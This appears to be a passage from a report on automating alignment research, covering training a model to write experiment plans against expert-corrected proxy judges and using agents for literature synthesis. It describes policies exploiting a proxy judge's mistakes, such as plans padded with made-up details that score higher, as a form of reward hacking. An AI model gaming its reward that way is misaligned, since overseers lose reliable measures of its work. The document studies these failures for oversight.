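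The method is meant for cases where experts can judge a plan well but don't have time to judge the tens of thousands that training produces. It therefore addresses fuzzy tasks but not hard-to-supervise ones, where experts are systematically wrong.

### How expert comments update a cheap judge

To save expert time, Ye and Benton had a copy of Haiku do most of the grading. This copy is the proxy judge, and feedback from Opus corrects it from time to time. In one version of the method, the corrections take the form of new grading instructions:

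1. Haiku writes plans for the training proposals, and Opus grades a sample of them with written comments.
2. Opus compares its own reports on ten plans with the proxy's and writes a rubric to bring the proxy's grades closer to its own. It writes ten such rubrics, and the software keeps the three that agree best with Opus on other plans.
3. Haiku trains for 50 steps, with the proxy's average grade under these rubrics as the reward.
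4. Opus grades about 100 new plans. If its average score hasn't clearly fallen, Haiku trains for another 50 steps. A clear fall is a sign of over-optimisation, meaning that the plans are improving by the proxy's standard and getting worse by the expert's.
5. After a fall, Opus comments on fresh plans and writes new rubrics, and training resumes.

The comments have to be on Haiku's current plans because the plans change during training. A proxy corrected on early plans may grade later ones badly, especially if Haiku has learned to exploit the proxy's mistakes.

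In the other version, Ye and Benton changed the proxy's weights by training it to reproduce Opus's written reports and scores. They repeated this with new reports every 250 steps, whether or not there were signs of over-optimisation.

### How much of the gain each judge recovered

To find out how much Haiku could improve, the team first had Opus grade every plan in training. This training used up to roughly 100,000 graded plans and raised Haiku's average score by 18 points. The table shows the performance gap recovered by each cheaper method, which is the share of that 18-point gain it achieved.

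| Method | Share of the 18-point gain | Use of the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Opus grades every plan | 100% by definition | Up to roughly 100,000 plans |
| Proxy with no corrections | 39% | Only to decide when to stop |
| Proxy with rubrics | About 35% | About 30 times fewer plans |
| Proxy fine-tuned on written reports and scores | 100% | About 10 times fewer plans |
| Better instructions for Haiku, no training | 25% | Roughly 100 to 1,000 plans |

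Rubrics therefore didn't help on this task. Most of the gain came before the first rewrite, and showing the proxy examples of Opus's grading worked no better. Even when the proxy got no corrections, the team checked Haiku's plans with Opus every 50 to 100 steps and kept the last version before the score fell. Without those checks, a developer training against that proxy would probably have ended up with worse plans.

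The 100% figures depend on where the team stopped the direct training. Further training led to mode collapse, in which a model writes much the same thing every time, so the team chose a cut-off by hand. If a better-managed run could have gained 24 points, a proxy that recovered 18 would have closed only 75% of the gap. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice, so the difference between 35% and 39% is probably noise.

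A tenth of the expert samples is still a large number. The lighter of the two fine-tuned versions began with 3,000 graded plans, or about ten for each training proposal, and added 1,500 at each update. If a human expert spent 45 minutes on each plan, the first 3,000 would take 2,250 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person.

It is also unclear how much the later updates to the proxy helped. In the alignment setting, further rounds of fine-tuning often failed to bring its grades closer to Opus's. The evidence for updating comes from a second setting, in which Qwen3-8B learned to write short stories with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. When the team restarted training from scratch, proxies that had seen later stories recovered the full gain, unlike the one that had seen only early stories.

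### Written comments and bare scores

In the story setting, Ye and Benton also trained one proxy to predict only the expert's scores, without the comments, using as many graded stories as their largest fine-tuned version had. Over-optimisation set in within 200 steps after every update. The proxy trained on full reports lasted much longer before over-optimisation set in, and it recovered the full gain.

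This comparison doesn't isolate the value of the expert's comments, because only one of the two proxies also wrote a critique before giving a score. Writing a critique might make a judge harder to fool even if it had learned nothing from the comments.

Another experiment provides better evidence. The team showed the proxy the expert's comments on a story but not the score, and had it write its own grading. They then trained the proxy to produce that grading without seeing the comments. This recovered about 80% of the gain, as much as training on both comments and scores did with the same amount of data. If this also holds for human experts, they could explain what is wrong with a plan without deciding whether it deserves a score of 62 or 65. The team didn't repeat either experiment with alignment plans.

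### Why agreement with the expert didn't guarantee improvement

A developer would like to know whether a proxy is good enough before training against it. Ye and Benton measured this with the advantage correlation. For each proposal, the model writes several plans, and both judges score them. The measure is the correlation between the two judges' advantages (each plan's score relative to its group), averaged over proposals:

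ρ = average over proposals of corr(A_proxy, A_expert)

Raw scores would be misleading here. A proxy that could separate easy proposals from hard ones would agree with the expert overall, even if it couldn't identify the better of two plans for the same proposal, which is the comparison training depends on.

The case for the measure rests on a simple approximation. If one small training step changes each plan's probability in proportion to its proxy advantage, the expert's average score changes by about

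η × average of (R_expert × A_proxy)

where η is the size of the step and R_expert is the expert's score. When the two judges' advantages tend to rise and fall together, this average is positive and the expert's score should rise.

In the story experiments, the expert's score sometimes fell later in training even though some proxies still correlated positively with it. The team's step-by-step estimates overwhelmingly predicted gains even then. Ye and Benton suggest this happened partly because quality improves gradually but can collapse suddenly when the model becomes incoherent, invents facts or writes at great length.

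An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that 49.5% of a model's plans are vague, 49.5% are specific, and 1% are padded with made-up details. The proxy scores them 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, and the expert scores them 0.4, 0.6 and 0.1. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.72, which looks good. The table applies the earlier formula for the effect of training, where a smaller b means more training.

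| Stage | Padded plans | Proxy's average | Expert's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| b = 0.2 | 6% | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| b = 0.1 | 26% | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| b = 0.05 | 89% | 0.87 | 0.16 |

The expert's score rises slightly and then collapses, while the proxy's keeps rising. A test might also miss the problem, because there is an 85% chance that a sample of 16 plans contains no padded ones, and the two judges would then agree perfectly.

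Agreement with the expert is still useful for choosing between proxies of the same kind, since rubrics that agreed more at the start usually led to larger gains. But agreement declined during training, and measuring it cleanly took on the order of 1,000 graded samples. In the rubric experiments, choosing between proxies and checking for over-optimisation used most of the expert's time.

### What the 18 points measure

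Ye and Benton report no human ratings of the plans, and nobody carried out any of the plans. Their results show that Haiku can learn to write plans that Opus scores more highly, and that a smaller judge can learn to replace Opus in training, but not that the plans would lead to better experiments. If Opus overrates elaborate measurements or overlooks a confounder, training that recovers the full gain in Opus's scores may reward the same mistakes.

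Human experts might also be harder to imitate. Ye and Benton acknowledge that their expert is a simplification, although its scores varied when it graded the same story more than once. Haiku and Opus come from the same company and may share preferences about what a good plan looks like. Without corrections, the Haiku proxy recovered 39% of the gain in the alignment setting, while the Qwen proxy recovered only 8% in the story setting. Shared preferences could explain the difference, but Ye and Benton attribute Haiku's better result to its greater ability, and the tasks differed too.

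### Plans that human experts compared

Another study of research plans, *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, did include people and mostly covered machine learning in general. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) had language models extract a research goal and ten grading criteria from each of 6,872 conference papers, then trained Qwen3-30B to write plans of up to 750 words for these goals.

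The judge was a frozen copy of the same model and, unlike the planner, could see the criteria. A criterion counted as met only if the judge found that the relevant part of the plan violated none of seven general guidelines, such as being specific and avoiding unnecessary cost. The reward was the share of criteria met, with a penalty for exceeding the word limit.

Goel and colleagues then recruited 25 machine-learning experts to compare plans from before and after training for 100 goals. Three experts assessed each pair, with 45 minutes for each assessment. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of assessments, though its average score was only modestly higher, at 7.9 out of 10 compared with 7.3 before training.

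| Quality | Preferred the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Meets the stated requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely to lead to better results | 73.4% |
| Tests its hypotheses soundly | 72.5% |
| Clear to carry out | 43.7% |
| Feasible, without needless complexity | 36.4% |

This is better evidence that rubric training improves research plans than a model's scores are, although nobody ran these plans either. The drop in feasibility would matter a lot for a task like Haiku's, where the experiment has to fit into a week.

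The training judge apparently caused some of this drop. As training went on, it rated the plans as more and more efficient, while Claude Sonnet 4, which had no part in the reward, rated them as less efficient. The two judges' overall scores began to diverge after about 120 steps, and later plans contained superfluous detail. The experts saw plans from step 100, before the overall scores diverged. Plans can therefore become harder to carry out while their overall score is still improving, and a developer who tracks only that score would miss the problem.

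Using a stronger model to detect over-optimisation also has limits. Goel and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4's rubric scores to decide when to stop training. When they later asked models to choose the better plan in each pair, Claude agreed with the expert majority only 50% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-5. Choosing between plans differs from scoring them against a rubric, but the result is a reason to have people check the stopping point too.

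### Do planning skills carry over between fields?

Goel and colleagues also trained models on medical papers and on arXiv preprints from eight subjects, and tested them outside their fields. On the arXiv goals, the untrained model met 27.3% of the criteria, the model trained on arXiv papers met 30.6%, and the model trained on medical papers met 32.1%. The medical model scored about 15% higher than the untrained one on machine-learning goals. This suggests training taught general habits, such as specifying details and justifying choices, which could help with alignment plans too.

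However, only language models judged the plans outside machine learning, and they disagreed. When asked which plan was better overall, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro usually preferred plans from models trained on that field. Claude Sonnet 4 preferred them in only 29% of the arXiv comparisons and 29% of the medical ones. Yet when Claude marked the plans against the criteria, the trained models' plans met more of them than the untrained model's did in both fields. A plan can evidently meet more criteria and still seem worse overall, perhaps because it has become too complicated. Claude also agreed least with the human experts on machine-learning plans, so its preferences may deserve less weight than the other two models'.

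The human comparison in machine learning is more relevant to alignment than the medical results, because the proposals that Ye and Benton used are also for experiments on models. But all of these research goals come from finished papers, so they mostly describe problems that somebody has already solved. The problem in a research proposal may turn out to be unsolvable, and sometimes the best first experiment is one that would quickly show the idea doesn't work.

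### Criteria taken from finished papers

*PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) identifies another problem with the criteria. A language model judged that 31% of the criteria in the machine-learning set and 34% in the arXiv set could be inferred from the research goal alone, so a planner might earn part of its reward by restating the goal.

The objection is fair but probably doesn't explain the experts' preferences. Goel and colleagues intended some criteria to check whether a plan met the stated requirements, and their judge was supposed to reject vague promises to meet them. The experts rated 84% of the criteria as at least necessary for a good plan. They also found the trained model's experiments sounder, which restating the goal wouldn't achieve.

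Wang and colleagues base each question on a paper's goal and background. They base the criteria on a reference answer drawn from the paper's methods and experiments. In their data, a model could infer only 3.7% of the criteria from the question. Models trained on these criteria improved on all five benchmarks, but a single model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote the criteria, measured how many could be inferred from the question, and graded the benchmarks. Criteria drawn from a paper's methods could also penalise a good plan that approaches the problem differently.

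Neither way of writing criteria would work for an alignment proposal that nobody has carried out, because both take the criteria from a finished paper. Experts can still comment on such a proposal, which is the main advantage of Ye and Benton's approach. The drawback is that the reward then depends entirely on the expert's opinion of the plan.

### How to test the alignment plans

The proposals came from earlier groups of researchers, some of whom have presumably carried out their projects. Those who have could compare plans the model wrote before and after training, without knowing which was which. They would know which first experiments had been useful and which had wasted a month, although they might favour plans that resembled their own.

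A more expensive test would be to run the plans. At $30,000 a month, a one-week experiment could cost up to about $7,000, so running both plans for 20 proposals would take 40 weeks and up to $280,000. Agents could do much of the engineering, as they did for the rejected NeurIPS papers. Researchers who hadn't seen the plans could then estimate each proposal's chance of success before and after reading the results. A larger change would suggest a more informative experiment, but a flawed experiment can also change people's minds, so someone would have to repeat at least the experiments with the most surprising results.

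## Should literature synthesis be the first alignment task given to agents?

Literature review is an obvious candidate for the first alignment task to give agents. An agent can write a review in minutes or hours, and readers can check much of it by opening the sources, whereas testing research plans by running them takes months.

### Why start here

Deep-research agents already practise something close to literature review, since their training rewards finding documents and describing them accurately. A reader can also check a cited sentence for mistakes by comparing it with its source.

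Agents can write literature syntheses cheaply. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that answers questions about scientific literature, using a paper collection that DeepRubric later drew on. The system cost between $0.003 and $0.05 per computer science question, depending on the underlying model, while experts took an average of 56 minutes to answer similar questions. Chen and colleagues estimated that model use for an automated alignment researcher cost roughly $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid their human researchers.

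Agents can also read more than people can. *Automating the practice of science* argues that a person can combine perhaps a few hundred articles, chosen partly through their own expertise and bias, while language models might cover thousands or even millions, in many languages. A model that can process more articles doesn't necessarily weigh them well. But much of the other work depends on knowing the literature, since an agent that doesn't know what others have tried will repeat it.

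### Errors that no citation reveals

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *LitReview Arena* that reviews influence how researchers group methods, which evidence they treat as settled and which gaps they pursue. In the invented example about admitting uncertainty, if a review says the habit is known to carry over to long tasks, nobody may test whether it does. Deciding what a set of papers shows together is also one of the hard-to-supervise tasks, so giving agents the review can mean giving them that judgment too.

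A reader can open every citation in a literature synthesis and still learn nothing about a paper it omitted. For this reason, the 2025 field review had to go back to checking links by hand.

Experts don't fully agree on what a review should include, either. For ten questions, Asai and colleagues had two annotators separately list the key points of a good answer, then scored the same model answers against each list. Excluding general criteria such as length, the two sets of scores had an average correlation of only about 0.6.

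Researchers who rely on a shared review also miss the same papers. Suppose that ten researchers search separately and each has a 20% chance of missing an important paper. If their searches are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. If they all rely on one review with a 10% chance of missing it, they all miss it 10% of the time. Each researcher is less likely to miss the paper, but the field is more likely to overlook it entirely. Real searches are not independent, so one in ten million is too optimistic, but the direction of the effect is clear.

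People who rely on an agent's review also miss what they would have learned by reading the papers themselves. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) treats that reading as an essential step because it is how researchers learn what others have done. People who supervise automated alignment research will need that knowledge to notice when an agent's review is wrong.

### How agents compare with experts

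OpenScholar searches 45 million open-access papers, divided into passages of 250 words. It also queries Semantic Scholar and runs a web search of academic sites only. A ranking model picks the most relevant passages, giving some extra weight to highly cited papers, and a language model drafts an answer from the top ten. The language model then writes up to three comments on its draft, searches again if a comment identifies a gap, revises the answer and checks the citations. If used unchanged on alignment literature, this design would miss most forum posts and favour well-known papers.

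Sixteen scientists compared OpenScholar's answers with 108 written by PhD students and postdoctoral researchers. They preferred OpenScholar's 70% of the time when it ran on GPT-4o and 51% when it ran on a specially trained 8-billion-parameter model. They preferred the answers from GPT-4o without the search system about 31% of the time, and Asai and colleagues found that 78–90% of the papers it cited did not exist.

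Length probably contributed to the preference. According to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’*, the system's answers averaged 706 or 1,447 words, depending on the version, compared with 424 for the experts' answers. The study attributes the system's advantage mainly to greater breadth and depth. The experts also spent about an hour on each answer, far less than a careful review takes.

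On these 108 questions, the scientists preferred the version with weaker source support. Its combined score for citation precision and recall was 37.5, compared with 42.8 for the other version. The paper later appeared in *Nature*, and Nature Asia (2026) reports the team's warning that such systems cannot fully automate literature synthesis.

Zhao and colleagues set a harder task, writing full review drafts on topics taken from well-cited AI surveys. They recruited 105 researchers, who made about 3,000 judgments comparing anonymous drafts in their own areas. AI systems won 208 of 904 decisive matches against human drafts, or 23%.

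GPT-5.2 was the best system overall, and the table shows how far its ratings fell below those of the human drafts. Under the usual Elo formula from chess, a competitor rated d points lower should win a share of 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(d/400)) of its matches.

| Quality | GPT-5.2's rating gap | Implied share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| Support for claims | 29 | 46% |
| Coverage of the literature | 155 | 29% |
| Structure | 180 | 26% |
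| Overall usefulness | 220 | 22% |
| Research suggestions | 249 | 19% |

The shares are rough. The overall win rate is almost equal to GPT-5.2's, though weaker systems should have pulled it well below. Pairs of experts also agreed only 56% of the time on support and on suggestions, compared with 86% on overall usefulness. Still, the pattern fits how developers train these agents. GPT-5.2 nearly matched people on supporting claims, which automatic checkers can reward, and did much worse at organising a field and proposing what to study next.

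*DeepSurvey* (2026) reached the opposite overall result. In blind comparisons, experts preferred the system's surveys to human ones 83.3% of the time, although the two were level on writing quality. That evaluation seems to rest on only 24 judgments, so the larger study deserves more weight. But the studies tested different systems, and GPT-5.2 is no longer a leading model, so neither settles how the agents of late 2026 compare with experts.

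The faults are fairly consistent across studies. A manual check in *SurveyAgent-HKA* (2026) recorded 16 cases of thin discussion and 13 of missing topics or sections, but only 5 of unsuitable language. The paper recommends human help with choosing papers and drafting the outline, because mistakes at those stages are hard to correct later. In *Writing literature reviews with AI*, Claude's review of papers it had chosen itself seemed competent at first but discussed them too generally. A second version had the same fault, even though people had chosen the papers.

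Language-model judges are a poor guide to this kind of quality. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) counts literature agents among the most mature research products, but notes that developers still evaluate survey writers mainly with such judges, along with citation counts and the share of a known bibliography that a system recovers. When Zhao and colleagues used an open Qwen model as the judge, it ranked the human drafts eighth of ten and GPT-5.2 first. It agreed with experts on overall usefulness 61% of the time, while two judge models agreed with each other 75% of the time. Training an agent against either judge could therefore produce reviews that experts consider worse, and checking them with the other judge might not reveal the problem.

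The correlation between the judge's ranking and the experts' rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when the judge was given research gaps that experts had identified and examples of expert decisions on similar drafts. Both figures are imprecise because there were only ten competitors. Zhao and colleagues warn that a judge calibrated this way could amplify mainstream styles and fashionable topics.

### Four librarians and one survey

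In alignment research, Chen and colleagues' automated researchers surveyed the literature on one alignment failure before running any experiments. Four agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 each took a different topic: general methods of safety training, methods for that particular failure, why the failure arises and how researchers measure it, and recent related work.

The librarians wrote one entry per method, explaining the idea, when it would or wouldn't help, and how to reproduce it, including the training settings. The five agents that ran the experiments could consult the survey at any time, add entries to it and search the web themselves. During the sycophancy run, for example, one agent added an entry on training methods that help a model keep its general abilities.

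To measure the survey's value, Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy project with parts of the system removed. The table gives the share of the possible improvement that the best of the first 150 scored methods achieved.

| What the agents could use | Improvement achieved |
|---|---|
| Survey, internet and each other's results | 23.3% |
| Survey and internet, but not each other's results | 17.1% |
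| Survey written beforehand, no internet | 29.4% |
| Neither survey nor internet | 20.7% |

The last two rows differ only in the survey, which seems to add almost nine points. But a comparison of the first and third rows puts the team without internet access six points ahead. Chance is a likelier explanation for this than harm from web access, since each row is a single run, and Chen and colleagues report that repeated runs of one set-up differed by more than either gap. The ablation is therefore only weak evidence that the survey helped.

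It also measures how useful the survey is for raising benchmark scores, not how complete it is. An agent that follows a faulty recipe may discover the fault when the method fails, but it can't discover from experiments that the survey left a method out. The agents' own web searches could fill some gaps, though nearly all their sycophancy methods still followed one established approach. A review of conceptual work would lack even the partial check that experiments provide.

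### Condensing a literature into a few new papers

Automated researchers may soon produce more papers than people can read. Bowkis and colleagues propose "compactification" instead of trusting an agent to pick out the most important ones. An agent would periodically write a small number of new research outputs that capture what the whole collection taught. A second agent would read only these and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers. The better its predictions, the higher the first agent's score, which could also serve as a training reward.

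People would have fewer outputs to check, and a safety assessment would have fewer correlated results to combine. The score also penalises omissions, which a citation check does not do. If a condensed version leaves out a surprising result, the second agent will probably predict it wrongly.

To see what the score measures, suppose ten studies address the invented question. Eight count how often a model writes "I'm not sure" and conclude that the habit carries over to long tasks. Two check whether the model reports unfinished work and conclude that the habit doesn't carry over. Suppose the two are right, because models often write the phrase and then claim success. The second agent learns how each study measured the habit and predicts that study's conclusion.

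| Condensed version | Correct predictions | Right about the habit? |
|---|---|---|
| The habit carries over. | 8 of 10 | No |
| The habit doesn't carry over. | 2 of 10 | Yes |
| Studies that counted the phrase found carry-over, and studies that checked reports of unfinished work didn't. The phrase is the better measure, so the habit carries over. | 10 of 10 | No |
| The same findings, but the phrase is the worse measure, so the habit doesn't carry over. | 10 of 10 | Yes |

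The false one-line summary scores higher than the true one because most of the literature is wrong. The longer versions earn credit for keeping the disagreement and its likely source, which would help a careful reader. But the last two get the same score, although they reach opposite conclusions. The score measures fidelity to the literature, so a high score is evidence of truth only if the papers are mostly right.

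If one of the new outputs were an experiment that refuted the eight studies, reporting only its result could lower the score, even though that result would be the most valuable in the collection. Condensing also doesn't remove a shared flaw. Ten safety tests that rest on the same doubtful assumption are weak evidence whether a reader sees ten papers or one summary. The summary mainly makes readers less likely to multiply the results as if they were independent.

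The test would also need to account for published papers the second agent may remember from its training. Developers should measure how much the condensed version improves its predictions, or use papers newer than its training data. A length limit would stop the first agent from copying every conclusion. The two agents should come from different model families. If they share an assumption, the first can leave it unstated without losing points, and human readers may never learn that the conclusions depend on it.

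### An assignment in stages

The evidence favours having agents find and describe papers first, and letting them decide what a literature shows only much later. A research team could expand the task as the agents pass harder checks.

| Stage | What the agents write | Check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A list of relevant works | Recall of works that experts already know |
| 2 | Summaries of what each study did and found | Detection of planted errors |
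| 3 | A survey for other researchers and agents | Expert review of omissions, and a second survey written independently |
| 4 | A judgment of what the evidence jointly shows | Questions with known answers, then expert argument |

For the first check, several experts would list the works they consider essential, including forum posts and system cards, and keep the list private. If the agent finds 34 of 40, its recall is 85%. The team should also calculate recall separately for each type of source, because overall recall could be high even if the agent found no forum posts. A published review's bibliography would be a poor test, since the agent could find the review and copy its references.

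Planted errors test whether an agent reads critically. *A two-stage RAG-LLM pipeline for roadmapping neuroscience research in operational environments* lists mistakes that would be useful to plant, including a study that doesn't exist, a finding credited to the wrong source, and a summary that reflects the model's training data instead of the retrieved papers. The team could plant some errors in the documents the agent reads, and others in a finished review to test the people and agents who check it. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a more adversarial version, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a body of research and another team tries to find them with an agent's help.

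A small number of planted errors gives only a rough estimate of the agent's catch rate. If an agent catches 18 of 20, its measured rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%. Natural errors may also be harder to spot than planted ones. The team has to remove every planted error before anyone relies on the survey.

Experts checking for omissions should write down what they expect before they read the agent's survey, including objections and unresolved disputes as well as papers. Otherwise the survey's structure may limit what they think to look for. Asai and colleagues' annotators worked in a similar order, making lists from their own searches and then revising them after seeing model answers. Alignment teams should include experts from rival schools, who are likely to notice different gaps. Most of the money would go to the experts. At $150 an hour, three experts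 working eight hours each would cost $3,600, as much as 900 hours of an agent's time.

A second survey catches some of what the first one misses. Even people make enough mistakes to justify a second reader. In *SciDaSynth*, individual researchers extracting data from papers were less than 90% accurate on simple questions, with or without an AI tool. Chen and colleagues' librarians read one another's entries to avoid duplicating work, so they lose the check that a second reading would provide.

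Two surveys also allow an estimate of what both missed. If one finds a works, the other finds b, and c appear in both, the estimated total is

a × b ÷ c

Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. It assumes that the searches are independent and that either could find any relevant work. Suppose that 100 works are relevant but 30 are forum posts that neither agent can reach. If each agent finds 56 of the other 70 and they share 45, the estimate is 56 × 56 ÷ 45, or about 70. Together the agents have found 67 works, so they appear to have missed about 3 when they have missed 33. The two agents should therefore use different search tools as well as different models, and a person should examine every important disagreement between their surveys.

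At the fourth stage, teams could start with questions that experiments have since settled, and give the agents only the papers available before those experiments. An agent that repeatedly recognised when the earlier literature was wrong would show an ability that citation checks and compactification don't measure. For conceptual questions that remain open, the agents could set out the competing arguments, but researchers should be the ones to decide which questions are settled.
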